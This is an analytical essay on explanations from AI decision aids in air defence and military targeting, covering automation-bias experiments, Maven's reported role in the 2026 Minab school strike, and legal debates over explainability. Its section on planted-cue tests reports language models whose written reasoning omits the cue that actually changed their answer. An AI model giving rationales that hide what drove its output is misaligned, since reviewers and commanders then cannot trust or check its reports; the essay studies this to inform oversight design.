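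Students who saw the evidence chose correctly 91 per cent of the time with a recommendation and 86 per cent without one. Their correct decisions took 17.0 seconds with the recommendation and 18.9 without. However, students scrutinised the evidence slightly better without a recommendation, correctly judging whether it contained an error 94 per cent of the time instead of 93.

To reach 91 per cent, these students must have rejected nearly half of the aid's wrong recommendations, even if they accepted every correct one. The participants in the ship experiment rejected only about a quarter of the aid's wrong choices when they had a written reason.

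The display probably helped. One version showed only the software's final score for each capability, while a fuller version added a symbol for every factor in the calculation, so a factor the software missed had no symbol. Students made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds with the fuller version and 19.9 with the simpler one. A threat display could likewise reserve a space for each expected input, so that an officer would notice an empty "flight plan" box before reading a sentence about it.

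### A short reason with more detail on request

A layered explanation starts with a short reason and lets the officer open the rest. This should save time on easy contacts and provide evidence for difficult ones, if officers know when they need the extra detail.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in two experiments with 161 students, again using uninhabited vehicles. The students had 24 seconds to decide in the first experiment and 30 in the second, and the aid was right 80 per cent of the time. They could ask for a fuller explanation without penalty, but did so on only 41 per cent of missions, and 33 students never asked.

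In the first experiment, students asked for more detail on missions they considered difficult, but they did not ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. An officer might similarly open the details for a confusing contact and skip them for one that seems easy to classify but is actually an airliner.

Students were no more accurate when they could choose the amount of detail than when they always or never had the full explanation. In the first experiment, they accepted 88 per cent of correct advice with the short explanation, 92 per cent with the full one and 91 per cent when they could choose, but they were not significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. The extra detail mainly made them more inclined to agree with the aid, and having to choose raised their workload. Always having the full explanation shortened decision times overall, although the difference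 was not significant in the first experiment alone.

Software could open the details automatically instead. A review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reports that explanations work better when a specific need triggers them, such as low confidence or a high-risk action, than when they run continuously. Another review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found cases where showing several kinds of explanation at once increased mental effort or slowed people down. But a trigger based on low confidence would miss a wrong label that the system had assigned with high confidence. On the Gettysburg, the software could not have warned anyone without first detecting that its IFF data were unreliable.

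### When an explanation is worth its delay

A simple rule can combine these effects. Suppose that a commander would otherwise fire on a "hostile" label. An explanation is worth showing when:

e × d × Cw > (1 − e) × (f + h × t) × Cm

- e is the chance that the "hostile" label is wrong.
- d is the share of wrong labels that the commander catches because of the explanation.
- f is the share of correct labels that the commander rejects because of it.
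- t is the number of seconds it takes to read and consider.
- h is the added risk, per second of delay, of failing to stop a real attacker.
- Cw is the cost of a wrong shot, and Cm is the cost of a missed attacker.

The left side is the expected harm the explanation prevents, and the right side is the expected harm it causes through mistaken doubt and delay.

Suppose that 10 per cent of "hostile" labels are wrong, and that an explanation exposes 30 per cent of those but makes the commander reject 2 per cent of correct labels. When the label is correct, each second spent on the explanation adds half a percentage point of risk. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.030. An explanation that takes 8 seconds does more harm than good, because the harm is 0.9 × (0.02 + 0.005 × 8) = 0.054. One that takes 2 seconds is just worth showing, because the harm falls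 to 0.9 × (0.02 + 0.005 × 2) = 0.027.

The longest worthwhile delay changes quickly with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of these invented values and keeps the rest.

| Change | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 seconds |
| 20% of "hostile" labels are wrong | 11 seconds |
| The explanation exposes only 10% of wrong labels | Never worthwhile |
| A wrong shot is twice as costly as a missed attacker | 9.3 seconds |
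| Each second adds only 0.1 points of risk | 13.3 seconds |

The experiments suggest that 30 per cent may be too high for d. Asking people for a first judgement reduced their acceptance of bad advice by 15 points and took 14 seconds. With those two figures and the remaining invented values, the delay would be justified only if a wrong shot were at least 5.4 times as bad as a missed attacker. In the ship experiment, people followed wrong advice slightly more often when they were shown the reason than when they were not. If that difference is real, d is negative, and the explanation would not be worth showing even if people could read it instantly.

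Near the busy civil air route, where 84 per cent of "hostile" labels were wrong, the benefit would be 0.84 × 0.3 = 0.252, which is more than the 0.16 the commander could lose by missing every real attacker. But if the two mistakes were equally harmful, the commander would do even better by never firing on the label alone, with or without an explanation.

The risk per second is the hardest value to set because it changes during an engagement. With 54 seconds available, using the first few may add almost no risk, while a one-second delay at the end can make the interceptor launch too late. A display that tracked the remaining time could show the full evidence early on and later reduce it to a single item, such as "climbing" or "IFF faulty".

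## The Maven targeting system in the 2026 Iran war, and explanations written by language models

A ship's crew under missile attack has a few seconds to judge one urgent contact, while a headquarters planning air strikes may have hundreds or thousands of targets, most of which will not move, and too few people to examine each one properly. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US planners managed their targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Part of Maven ran on Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Large language models are neural networks that write text, so software built on one can produce explanations in paragraphs instead of scores or heat maps.

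### What Maven did in the war

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In a video Palantir posted in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the software identifying potential targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Staff previously used eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

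Officials have consistently said that people decide what to attack. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds but humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee much the same. Neither man said how long a person looked at each target or what the screen showed.

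Anonymous sources described the software in more detail. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Two of the Post's sources said that pairing Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Lyngaas's sources said that Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. These accounts do not clearly separate Claude's work from that of Maven's other software.

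A former senior defence official described the usual approval process to the Post. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. The process is the same whether a person or an AI system proposed the target.

Commentators have made stronger claims. An essay in War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, argues that AI in targeting "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. This is an opinion about how much the software influences people, and none of the reporting shows that Maven approved a strike.

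### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead. By September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some of its personnel had known within hours.

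The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by about 2016, and that it had a soccer pitch and play markings by 2018. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the database of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. According to Just Security, a legal website, the database still listed the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers reportedly prepared the strike without checking the data against current imagery.

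A July letter from a group of senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites press reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a tool with no connection to the targeting database. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the officials' imagery was older than reported or nobody recognised what it showed.

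The reports about AI's role come mainly from unnamed officials. Bloomberg's sources said that staff had entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and that the site was then recommended as a target for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

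Three sources gave CNN a different account of the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts came from a different program, or if different people saw them. A clearer explanation might help someone who received no warning, but would do little for someone who had decided to skip the check.

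| Question | What unnamed sources have said | What remains unestablished |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI find the target? | The site already had a military label; Maven recommended it for the first day | Whether planners would have chosen it without Maven |
| Did Claude handle this site? | Claude powered part of Maven | Whether it ranked or described the school |
| Did software warn anyone? | Some staff expected warnings from Maven; others ignored existing alerts | Which program gave the alerts, and who saw them |
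| Who approved the strike? | A three-star commander or someone higher usually approves | Who approved this one, and what evidence that person saw |

A former official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had kept target lists for Iran for decades. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call.

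Some human checks were also missing. The Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Bloomberg's report does not establish whether such a review would have raised doubts about the site.

Members of Congress have asked many of these questions. House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school, according to Livingstone. Senator Kaine asked in a letter what procedures lead to a review once an analyst raises a concern about a target (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). The investigator reportedly submitted an initial report in April, but in October Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was still calling for its release after news that officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026),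 a Russian regional site summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not named the causes.

### How many minutes each target gets

The main constraint in air defence is time, whereas for most fixed sites it is people's attention. Delay still matters when planners want to hit many sites before the enemy can respond, as they did on 28 February, and some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, can move.

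The information in a target database may also be much older than a ship's radar measurements of an aircraft, which are updated every few seconds. A single entry may combine a label from 2013, a photograph from 2019 and a coordinate from last week, so the display has to show how old each item is.

War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes a single person who never sleeps and decides on one target at a time. A headquarters has many reviewers, and several of them check each target:

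minutes per review = (reviewers × hours each works × 60) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

Suppose that 20 people each work 12 hours a day, and that every target needs an image review, an intelligence review and a legal review. These staffing figures are invented, but the pace of strikes is real. More than 1,000 targets were hit on the first day, and Cooper's *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026) gives a total of over 13,500 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 355 a day. The table treats each strike as one target, although some targets need several strikes.

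| Situation | Time for each review |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, reviewed in one day | 4.8 minutes |
| 355 targets, reviewed in one day | 13.5 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, reviewed over two days | 9.6 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, reviewed over two weeks | 67 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, one commander reading every file in a 12-hour day | 43 seconds |

The school was among the first day's targets, so its reviewers did not have to work at the pace of the strikes. With two weeks to prepare, even this small staff would have had over an hour for each review. Bloomberg's sources said that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, while the senators point out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning. The sources also said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Staff could have used the time saved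 to check the entries, but the software did not require them to.

The last row of the table shows why a commander's approval may add little protection. In 43 seconds, a commander can read a summary but not test it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

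Dividing the time equally is also wasteful. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 entries are out of date and that a thorough check, with a fresh image and a search of public sources, takes 30 minutes and always finds the mistake. The 20 reviewers together have 240 hours a day, enough for 480 checks. If they choose entries at random, they will find about five of the ten mistakes. Suppose instead that they sort the list by the age of the newest image, and that eight of the ten mistakes are among the oldest 300 entries. Checking those 300 takes 150 hours and finds all eight.

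Warnings help only if they are selective enough for staff to check them. If the software marks 700 of the 1,000 entries as old, checking those 700 takes 350 hours, and the staff have 240. Someone must then delay the strikes, add reviewers or skip some of the warnings. If the sources are right that alerts were ignored, it would be useful to know how many alerts the staff faced that week.

### Reasons in the form of a paragraph

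Reviewers with little time will want a summary. A language model can turn a file of images, reports and database entries into a few clear sentences, such as this invented one: "The compound is a naval facility with a perimeter wall and no sign of civilian use."

The model writes such a sentence one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the file and the words already written. If it gives its answer before the reason, the reason is more generated text, not a record of the calculation behind the answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, that text can influence the answer, but something in the file may still affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

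A language model can also put another program's explanation into words. For example, it could turn the Shapley values of a radar classifier into "The vehicle's outline mattered most." Any error in the values carries over into the model's wording, and the model may add others.

Martens and colleagues found that general users considered written versions of two kinds of explanation more convincing than the originals in about nine cases out of ten, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The written versions of Shapley-based explanations also greatly improved users' understanding of the model's reasoning. However, the most convincing explanation is not necessarily the most faithful to that reasoning.

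### Testing a rationale with a planted cue

Researchers cannot easily read a model's real reasons from its weights, but they can plant a reason and see whether the model's text mentions it. They first ask a question and record the answer. They then ask it again with a cue added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful rationale should mention it. The score is:

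faithfulness = rationales that mention the cue ÷ answers that changed to match the cue

Some answers would change anyway, because models do not always answer the same question the same way. Researchers also estimate how often this happens and correct for it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave six kinds of cue to two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an officer should not take a long, detailed rationale as a sign of honesty.

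Models' explanations appear much more faithful when nobody plants a cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. If a model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of those arguments must not be the real reason for its answer. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

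The first test is closer to targeting, because a target file nearly always contains a strong cue, the existing database label. Engineers could run the same test with military files by asking the model to classify 200 images of buildings known to be civilian, then asking again with the label "military facility" added. Suppose 80 answers change to "military" and 20 of those rationales mention the label. The other 60 might cite walls and gates instead. An officer reading one of those 60 would believe that the image and the database supported each other, when the model's conclusion had come entirely from the database label.

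Both experiments used models that have since been replaced, and the results may not apply to newer ones. The test takes few resources, so the supplier of a targeting system could repeat it on each new model before staff rely on the text it writes.

### When a written reason increases agreement

A rationale can be honest and still make decisions worse if it persuades people to accept wrong answers. Marusich, of the US Army's research laboratory, and her colleagues tested this with 320 online participants. Each participant read a table of facts about 20 people and judged either whether each student had passed a course or whether each adult earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o, a language model, supplied predictions that were right about 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the others also saw a paragraph that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

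The paragraphs made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral paragraph than when it came alone. The somewhat persuasive paragraph had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme one had even less effect, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

The researchers then looked at correct and incorrect predictions separately and found that a substantial part of the extra reliance was on incorrect ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs to be repeated, but it fits the main result. When a model is right 70 per cent of the time, following it more often should normally raise accuracy. For accuracy to stay level, reliance on incorrect predictions has to rise by about 2.3 times as many percentage points as reliance on correct ones (0.7 ÷ 0.3).

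The extremely persuasive paragraphs also slowed people down. Timing started only after the whole paragraph had appeared, so the measured delay leaves out most of the reading time. For a reviewer with 4.8 minutes per target, the actual delay would be longer.

Judging students' grades is very different from reviewing target files, and the participants had no deadline and no training. They also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which should have taught them to doubt the model. Reviewers in a war rarely get such feedback and may learn of a mistake only from the news. The paragraphs only interpreted facts already in the table, so they gave participants nothing new to check.

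### Sources, dates and follow-up questions

Unlike a heat map, a written rationale can link each sentence to the image or report behind it, so a reviewer can check the sentence against its source. The rationale's value then depends less on whether the model described its own workings faithfully.

The table shows how this could work for the invented sentence about the compound.

| Claim in the rationale | What the software should attach | What a reviewer might find |
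|---|---|---|
| "A naval facility" | The database entry, with its last editor and date | Nobody has changed the label for ten years |
| "A perimeter wall" | The image used and the newest one available | A newer image shows a second wall and a public entrance |
| "No sign of civilian use" | A list of the sources searched | Nobody searched school records or the web |

Ordinary software should copy the dates from the files, because a language model might leave one out or get it wrong. A line such as "Newest image: 2019" takes about a second to read. Such a line would have been useful at Minab if the reported age of the imagery is right and the reviewers had the time and the duty to act on it.

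A model that links to its sources can still cite five genuine reports and leave out a sixth that contradicts them. War on the Rocks describes a similar "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A reviewer should therefore be able to ask for the evidence against a label, which the Navy's display provided in the 1990s, and to search the sources without the model.

Follow-up questions are more practical in this work than in air defence, because the reviewer may have minutes to ask them. An officer could ask when somebody last confirmed the label, what else stands within 100 metres, or what would show that the site was civilian. But each answer is also generated text, so it needs its own sources. War on the Rocks warns that questioning the machine can use up the time the machine saves.

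People may expect too much of such a system because they can talk to it. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warned that some early products looked like an all-purpose "battle buddy", and that operators would use them for untested tasks. They recommended limiting language models to a defined set of tasks. The CENTCOM staff who reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence may have made this kind of mistake, whether or not a language model encouraged it. A notice saying "This system does not check whether the intelligence is current" would have corrected their belief.

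Designers can also make the software do the job those staff thought it did. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target, according to a person familiar with the work, who said it had already caught some anomalies. War on the Rocks proposes something similar, an AI "red team" that continually argues against each recommendation. Nobody has published how many bad targets Palantir's function finds or how many good ones it flags by mistake, and both numbers determine whether reviewers can keep up.

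A second program also doesn't help if it reads the same faulty entry as the first, just as a second classifier adds little when both depend on one broken IFF receiver. Asking the software "Has any analyst recorded a change at this site?" would have turned up the 2019 remark only if the software could search the separate tool that held it.

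## Legal and policy demands for explanation, and the case against relying on it

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to check what they attack, and the Pentagon and NATO have promised to use AI that their staff can understand. But as of early December 2026, neither the main treaty on targeting nor the US, NATO and UN texts on military AI require a system to explain a classification when a commander is about to act on it. One legal argument is that commanders need such explanations anyway. Several critics reply that explanations would help them little.

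### Verification, precautions and doubt

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, so the article requires more when there is more time. A crew with 15 seconds may manage one IFF query, while a planner with two weeks can order a new photograph. For operations at sea or in the air, the same article requires "all reasonable precautions", a slightly weaker standard.

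Under Article 50 of the Protocol, if it is doubtful whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian." Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the Article 50 rule applies only when doubt is substantial and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

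A presumption about doubt helps only if somebody has a doubt. A reviewer who sees only "military facility" on the screen has no reason to hesitate. Adding the line "Newest image: 2019" would provide one. An explanation can therefore matter legally even though the Protocol doesn't mention one.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law. These duties protect civilians, so they would not have covered the Tornado or the F/A-18s that US forces shot down by mistake.

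### What the Pentagon and NATO have promised

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand and that gives them clear feedback on the system's status. The Gettysburg's crew needed such feedback about their IFF. But the directive governs weapons, so it does not cover software that only ranks or describes targets.

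The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles apply to all its AI, including software that classifies threats. One of them, "traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for auditable methods and data sources. An engineer with good records could satisfy this principle even if the commander saw only a label.

NATO went further in 2021 by adopting an "Explainability and Traceability" principle, under which AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The word "appropriately" leaves each member to decide how much understanding is enough. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), West Point professor Scott Sullivan writes that NATO later retreated, keeping the principle in its revised strategy but setting no goals for achieving it. A US-led political declaration of November 2023 left out explainability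 and called only for transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation.

### The word that the UN talks removed

For more than ten years, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapon systems") drafted possible elements of an agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Software that labels a contact and then waits for a commander falls outside this definition.

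The definition might still cover some air defence systems. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record in September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do. On that reading, it might cover a Patriot battery even in semi-automatic mode, because the battery can also fire automatically.

The 2025 draft called for "understandable human-machine interfaces", training and measures against automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines. It did not use the word "explainable". A later draft did, and delegations disagreed about what the word should mean. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records several positions:

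- Spain wanted to keep "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", which it called cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law.
- Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because the terms have separate technical meanings.
- Britain wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use.
- Utrecht University, an observer, preferred to spread the substance of these terms across the text, for example by having states keep operational logs.

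Britain's wording came closest to giving a commander a right to reasons, because it covered a system's outputs, and a threat label is an output. The chair then revised the paragraph to say that people *can* understand a system, because it is difficult to ensure that they do. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see the terms as agreed concepts in humanitarian law.

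Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the talks' final report dropped all mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair said the remaining text requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An officer could get that understanding from a manual and a training course without learning why the system labelled a particular contact "hostile".

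Even this text is not binding. In November 2026 the treaty's parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the softened outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

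The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Such a limit would reduce the need for explanations, because fewer targets would depend on a judgement about how someone is using a building or a vehicle, though a classifier could still mistake a bulldozer for a tank.

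### Can a commander judge an output of unknown basis?

Sullivan argues that existing law already makes explanations necessary, whatever the newer texts leave out. His argument has four steps:

1. Before an attack, a commander must honestly and reasonably judge that the target is lawful and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
2. To make that judgement, the commander must know which facts support it and how much weight each one received.
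3. A complex neural network provides neither, and even its designers cannot trace how it reached a particular output.
4. A commander who relies on the output therefore cannot make the judgement that the law requires.

The second step is open to question. Officers reasonably rely on a radar's speed reading without knowing how the receiver filters echoes, because long testing has shown that the reading is accurate. A good test record could justify relying on a neural network in the same way. Sullivan himself accepts that AI may often distinguish military targets from civilians more accurately than people do.

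But "hostile" is a conclusion drawn from several facts, and a commander usually has other facts to add to it. This gives the second step some independent support. Suppose a commander will fire only if the probability that a contact is hostile reaches 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1 (the law sets no figure). Near the busy air route in the earlier example, the "hostile" label raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99. Other evidence must multiply them by a further 99 to reach the threshold. If the classifier has already used the missing IFF reply, the commander cannot count it again as part of that other evidence.

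A commander who doesn't know which inputs the label is based on may thus count the same evidence twice. This supports a narrower demand than Sullivan's, for a list of the network's inputs. Engineers can provide that list without interpreting any of the network's weights, and an officer can safely treat everything on it as already used.

His argument is stronger for proportionality, the rule for comparing expected civilian harm with the military advantage of an attack. Testers can check the label "T-72" against the vehicle's true type, but they have no correct answer for how much harm a particular advantage would justify. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" are possible here. A success rate therefore cannot replace reasons, and a system that reported only "attack proportionate" would give the commander nothing to assess.

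Explanation methods also address only part of the problem. Sullivan distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy, by users' lack of technical knowledge, and by a mismatch between how the network calculates and how people think. Heat maps and Shapley values are meant to address the mismatch, so they don't help an officer who lacks the clearance to see the intelligence report a label is based on.

### Deciding, testing and investigating

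Much of the disagreement comes from treating explanation as a single need. People need explanations at three different times, and a method that is useless at one time may work well at another.

| Use | Who needs the reasons | Time available | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding now | The commander | Seconds to hours | "No IFF reply; our IFF display is faulty" |
| Testing before deployment | Engineers, trainers and legal reviewers | Weeks to years | "The network relies on the grass around the tank" |
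| Investigating afterwards | Investigators, courts and the supplier | Weeks to years | "The software used a label that nobody had updated since 2013" |

Each use has a different legal basis. The duties to verify and take precautions apply when someone plans or decides on an attack. Before a weapon enters service, Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer who learns that a classifier depends on open grassland can restrict its use to that terrain. After an incident, states must investigate possible violations, and the GGE on LAWS draft called for effective internal mechanisms to do so.

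Investigators need a faithful explanation more than a fast one. An inquiry can wait the 87 minutes that the Shapley calculation for 20 image regions would take in the earlier example, which is too long for a ship under attack. Britain's delegation described traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output. This requires the ship to save the network's inputs, because investigators cannot rerun the network without them. A useful log would hold the sensor data, software version, label and screen display, each with its time. The Vincennes's data tapes served this purpose in 1988.

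### Wood: train with one system instead

Sullivan is concerned mainly with the moment of decision, which is where Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks explanations are least useful. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) accepts that explanations help engineers build systems and find faults. But when a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. A supervisor may not have time to read a full explanation, and a short one may leave out the factor that caused a mistake.

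He also warns that explanations could lower standards. A navy might treat explainability as a formality, or assume that anyone trained on one system can operate another by reading its explanations. He would rather pair each system with a person who has trained with it for a long time, as armies do with combat dogs. An experienced handler knows when a dog will behave predictably and when it may not, even though nobody can read the dog's mind. An animal psychologist who could explain dogs in general would predict that dog's behavior less well.

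Wood gives the example of his dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means he is looking for a place to relieve himself, and another means he has detected food and hopes to reach it before Wood does. A stranger with a written description of each kind would still struggle to tell them apart, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy's normal sniffing.

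Wood's example of the dog Buddy supports explanation more than he allows. He writes that what he must do, such as putting Buddy on the leash, depends on *why* Buddy is sniffing. He needs the reason and gets it from long familiarity with the dog's behaviour. A classifier gives its operator fewer such signs. Unless the display shows the difference, two "hostile" labels look identical even if one rests on a radar signature and the other on a missing IFF reply.

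Crews also gain familiarity slowly when errors are rare. Suppose a system mislabels one contact in 200, and each exercise reveals the true identity of 40 contacts. A crew would need about 50 exercises, on average, to see ten errors. A software update could then change the pattern of errors overnight, whereas a dog's would not change so suddenly. Engineers who use explanations in testing can collect errors from the whole fleet and teach every crew about them, but Patriot crews had no such lessons before the 2003 war.

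Wood's argument about the Vincennes incident is stronger. He attributes it to poor teamwork between people and machines, not to an opaque system, and explaining how Aegis worked would not have corrected the false reports of a descent. The experiments in which short explanations failed to reduce overreliance also support his caution about explanations at the moment of decision. They do not justify leaving explanations out of testing or investigation, and Wood does not propose that.

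### Robbins: if people know the right reasons, they can write the rules

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any general rule that AI must be explicable (his word for explainable). He agrees that such a rule is meant to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the machine's decision. But to do that, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable. Someone reviewing a loan refusal, for example, has to know that debt is a relevant reason and height is not. Robbins argues that if people know the acceptable considerations in advance, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

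Robbins considers the objection that an explanation might reveal something new. It might show that a diagnostic program relied on a particular eye colour, and researchers might then confirm that this colour indicates the disease. Robbins answers that doctors or programmers could then write the new sign into conventional rules. The explanation would have advanced medical knowledge, but it could not have justified the original diagnosis, because nobody yet knew whether eye colour was a good reason for it.

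He is largely right about tables of track data. Officers already know that speed, height, IFF and air lanes matter, and a readable threat score can use them directly. For a radar image, his argument fails at the last step, because recognising a good reason is easier than writing a rule to detect it. Any analyst knows that a gun barrel is a good reason to call a vehicle a tank, but it is hard to write down which of many thousands of pixel values amount to a gun barrel at every angle, so engineers train a network to find it. The analyst can then check the network's reason against a photograph.

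People can also reject a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. An engineer who sees that a network identified a tank by the surrounding grass knows something is wrong, even if nobody can say exactly what the network should have used. Robbins's argument is therefore weakest when applied to testing. Ordinary automation doesn't guarantee good decisions either, as Patriot's overly broad criteria showed.

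Robbins also holds that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision itself and the harm it could do, regardless of how it was made. A program that flags a mole as possibly cancerous need not give reasons, he argues, because the result is only a biopsy. By the same logic, an unexplained "hostile" label is a good enough reason for making a radio call or sending a fighter to look. But Robbins counts weapons targeting among the decisions that require an explanation, so firing a missile on the label would need one.

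### Kovite: people cannot explain themselves either

Demands for explanation often assume that a human decision-maker could have provided one. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, collects evidence that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words, and those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. Asked why, they mentioned the box or their mothers' shopping, but never the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women in photographs, and the researcher sometimes secretly switched the pictures. Participants noticed only 25 per cent of the switches, and those who missed them readily explained a choice they had not made.

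Her military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American nuclear missiles was false. His stated reasons were that five missiles were too few for a first strike, the warning system was new, the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radars had detected nothing. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", which Kovite thinks probably influenced him more.

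Kovite hopes that explainable AI could give commanders far from the scene a more accurate account than a soldier could. She does not conclude that it is unfair to demand from machines what people cannot provide. A more accurate account would be most valuable in an investigation, where investigators need to know what actually caused the decision.

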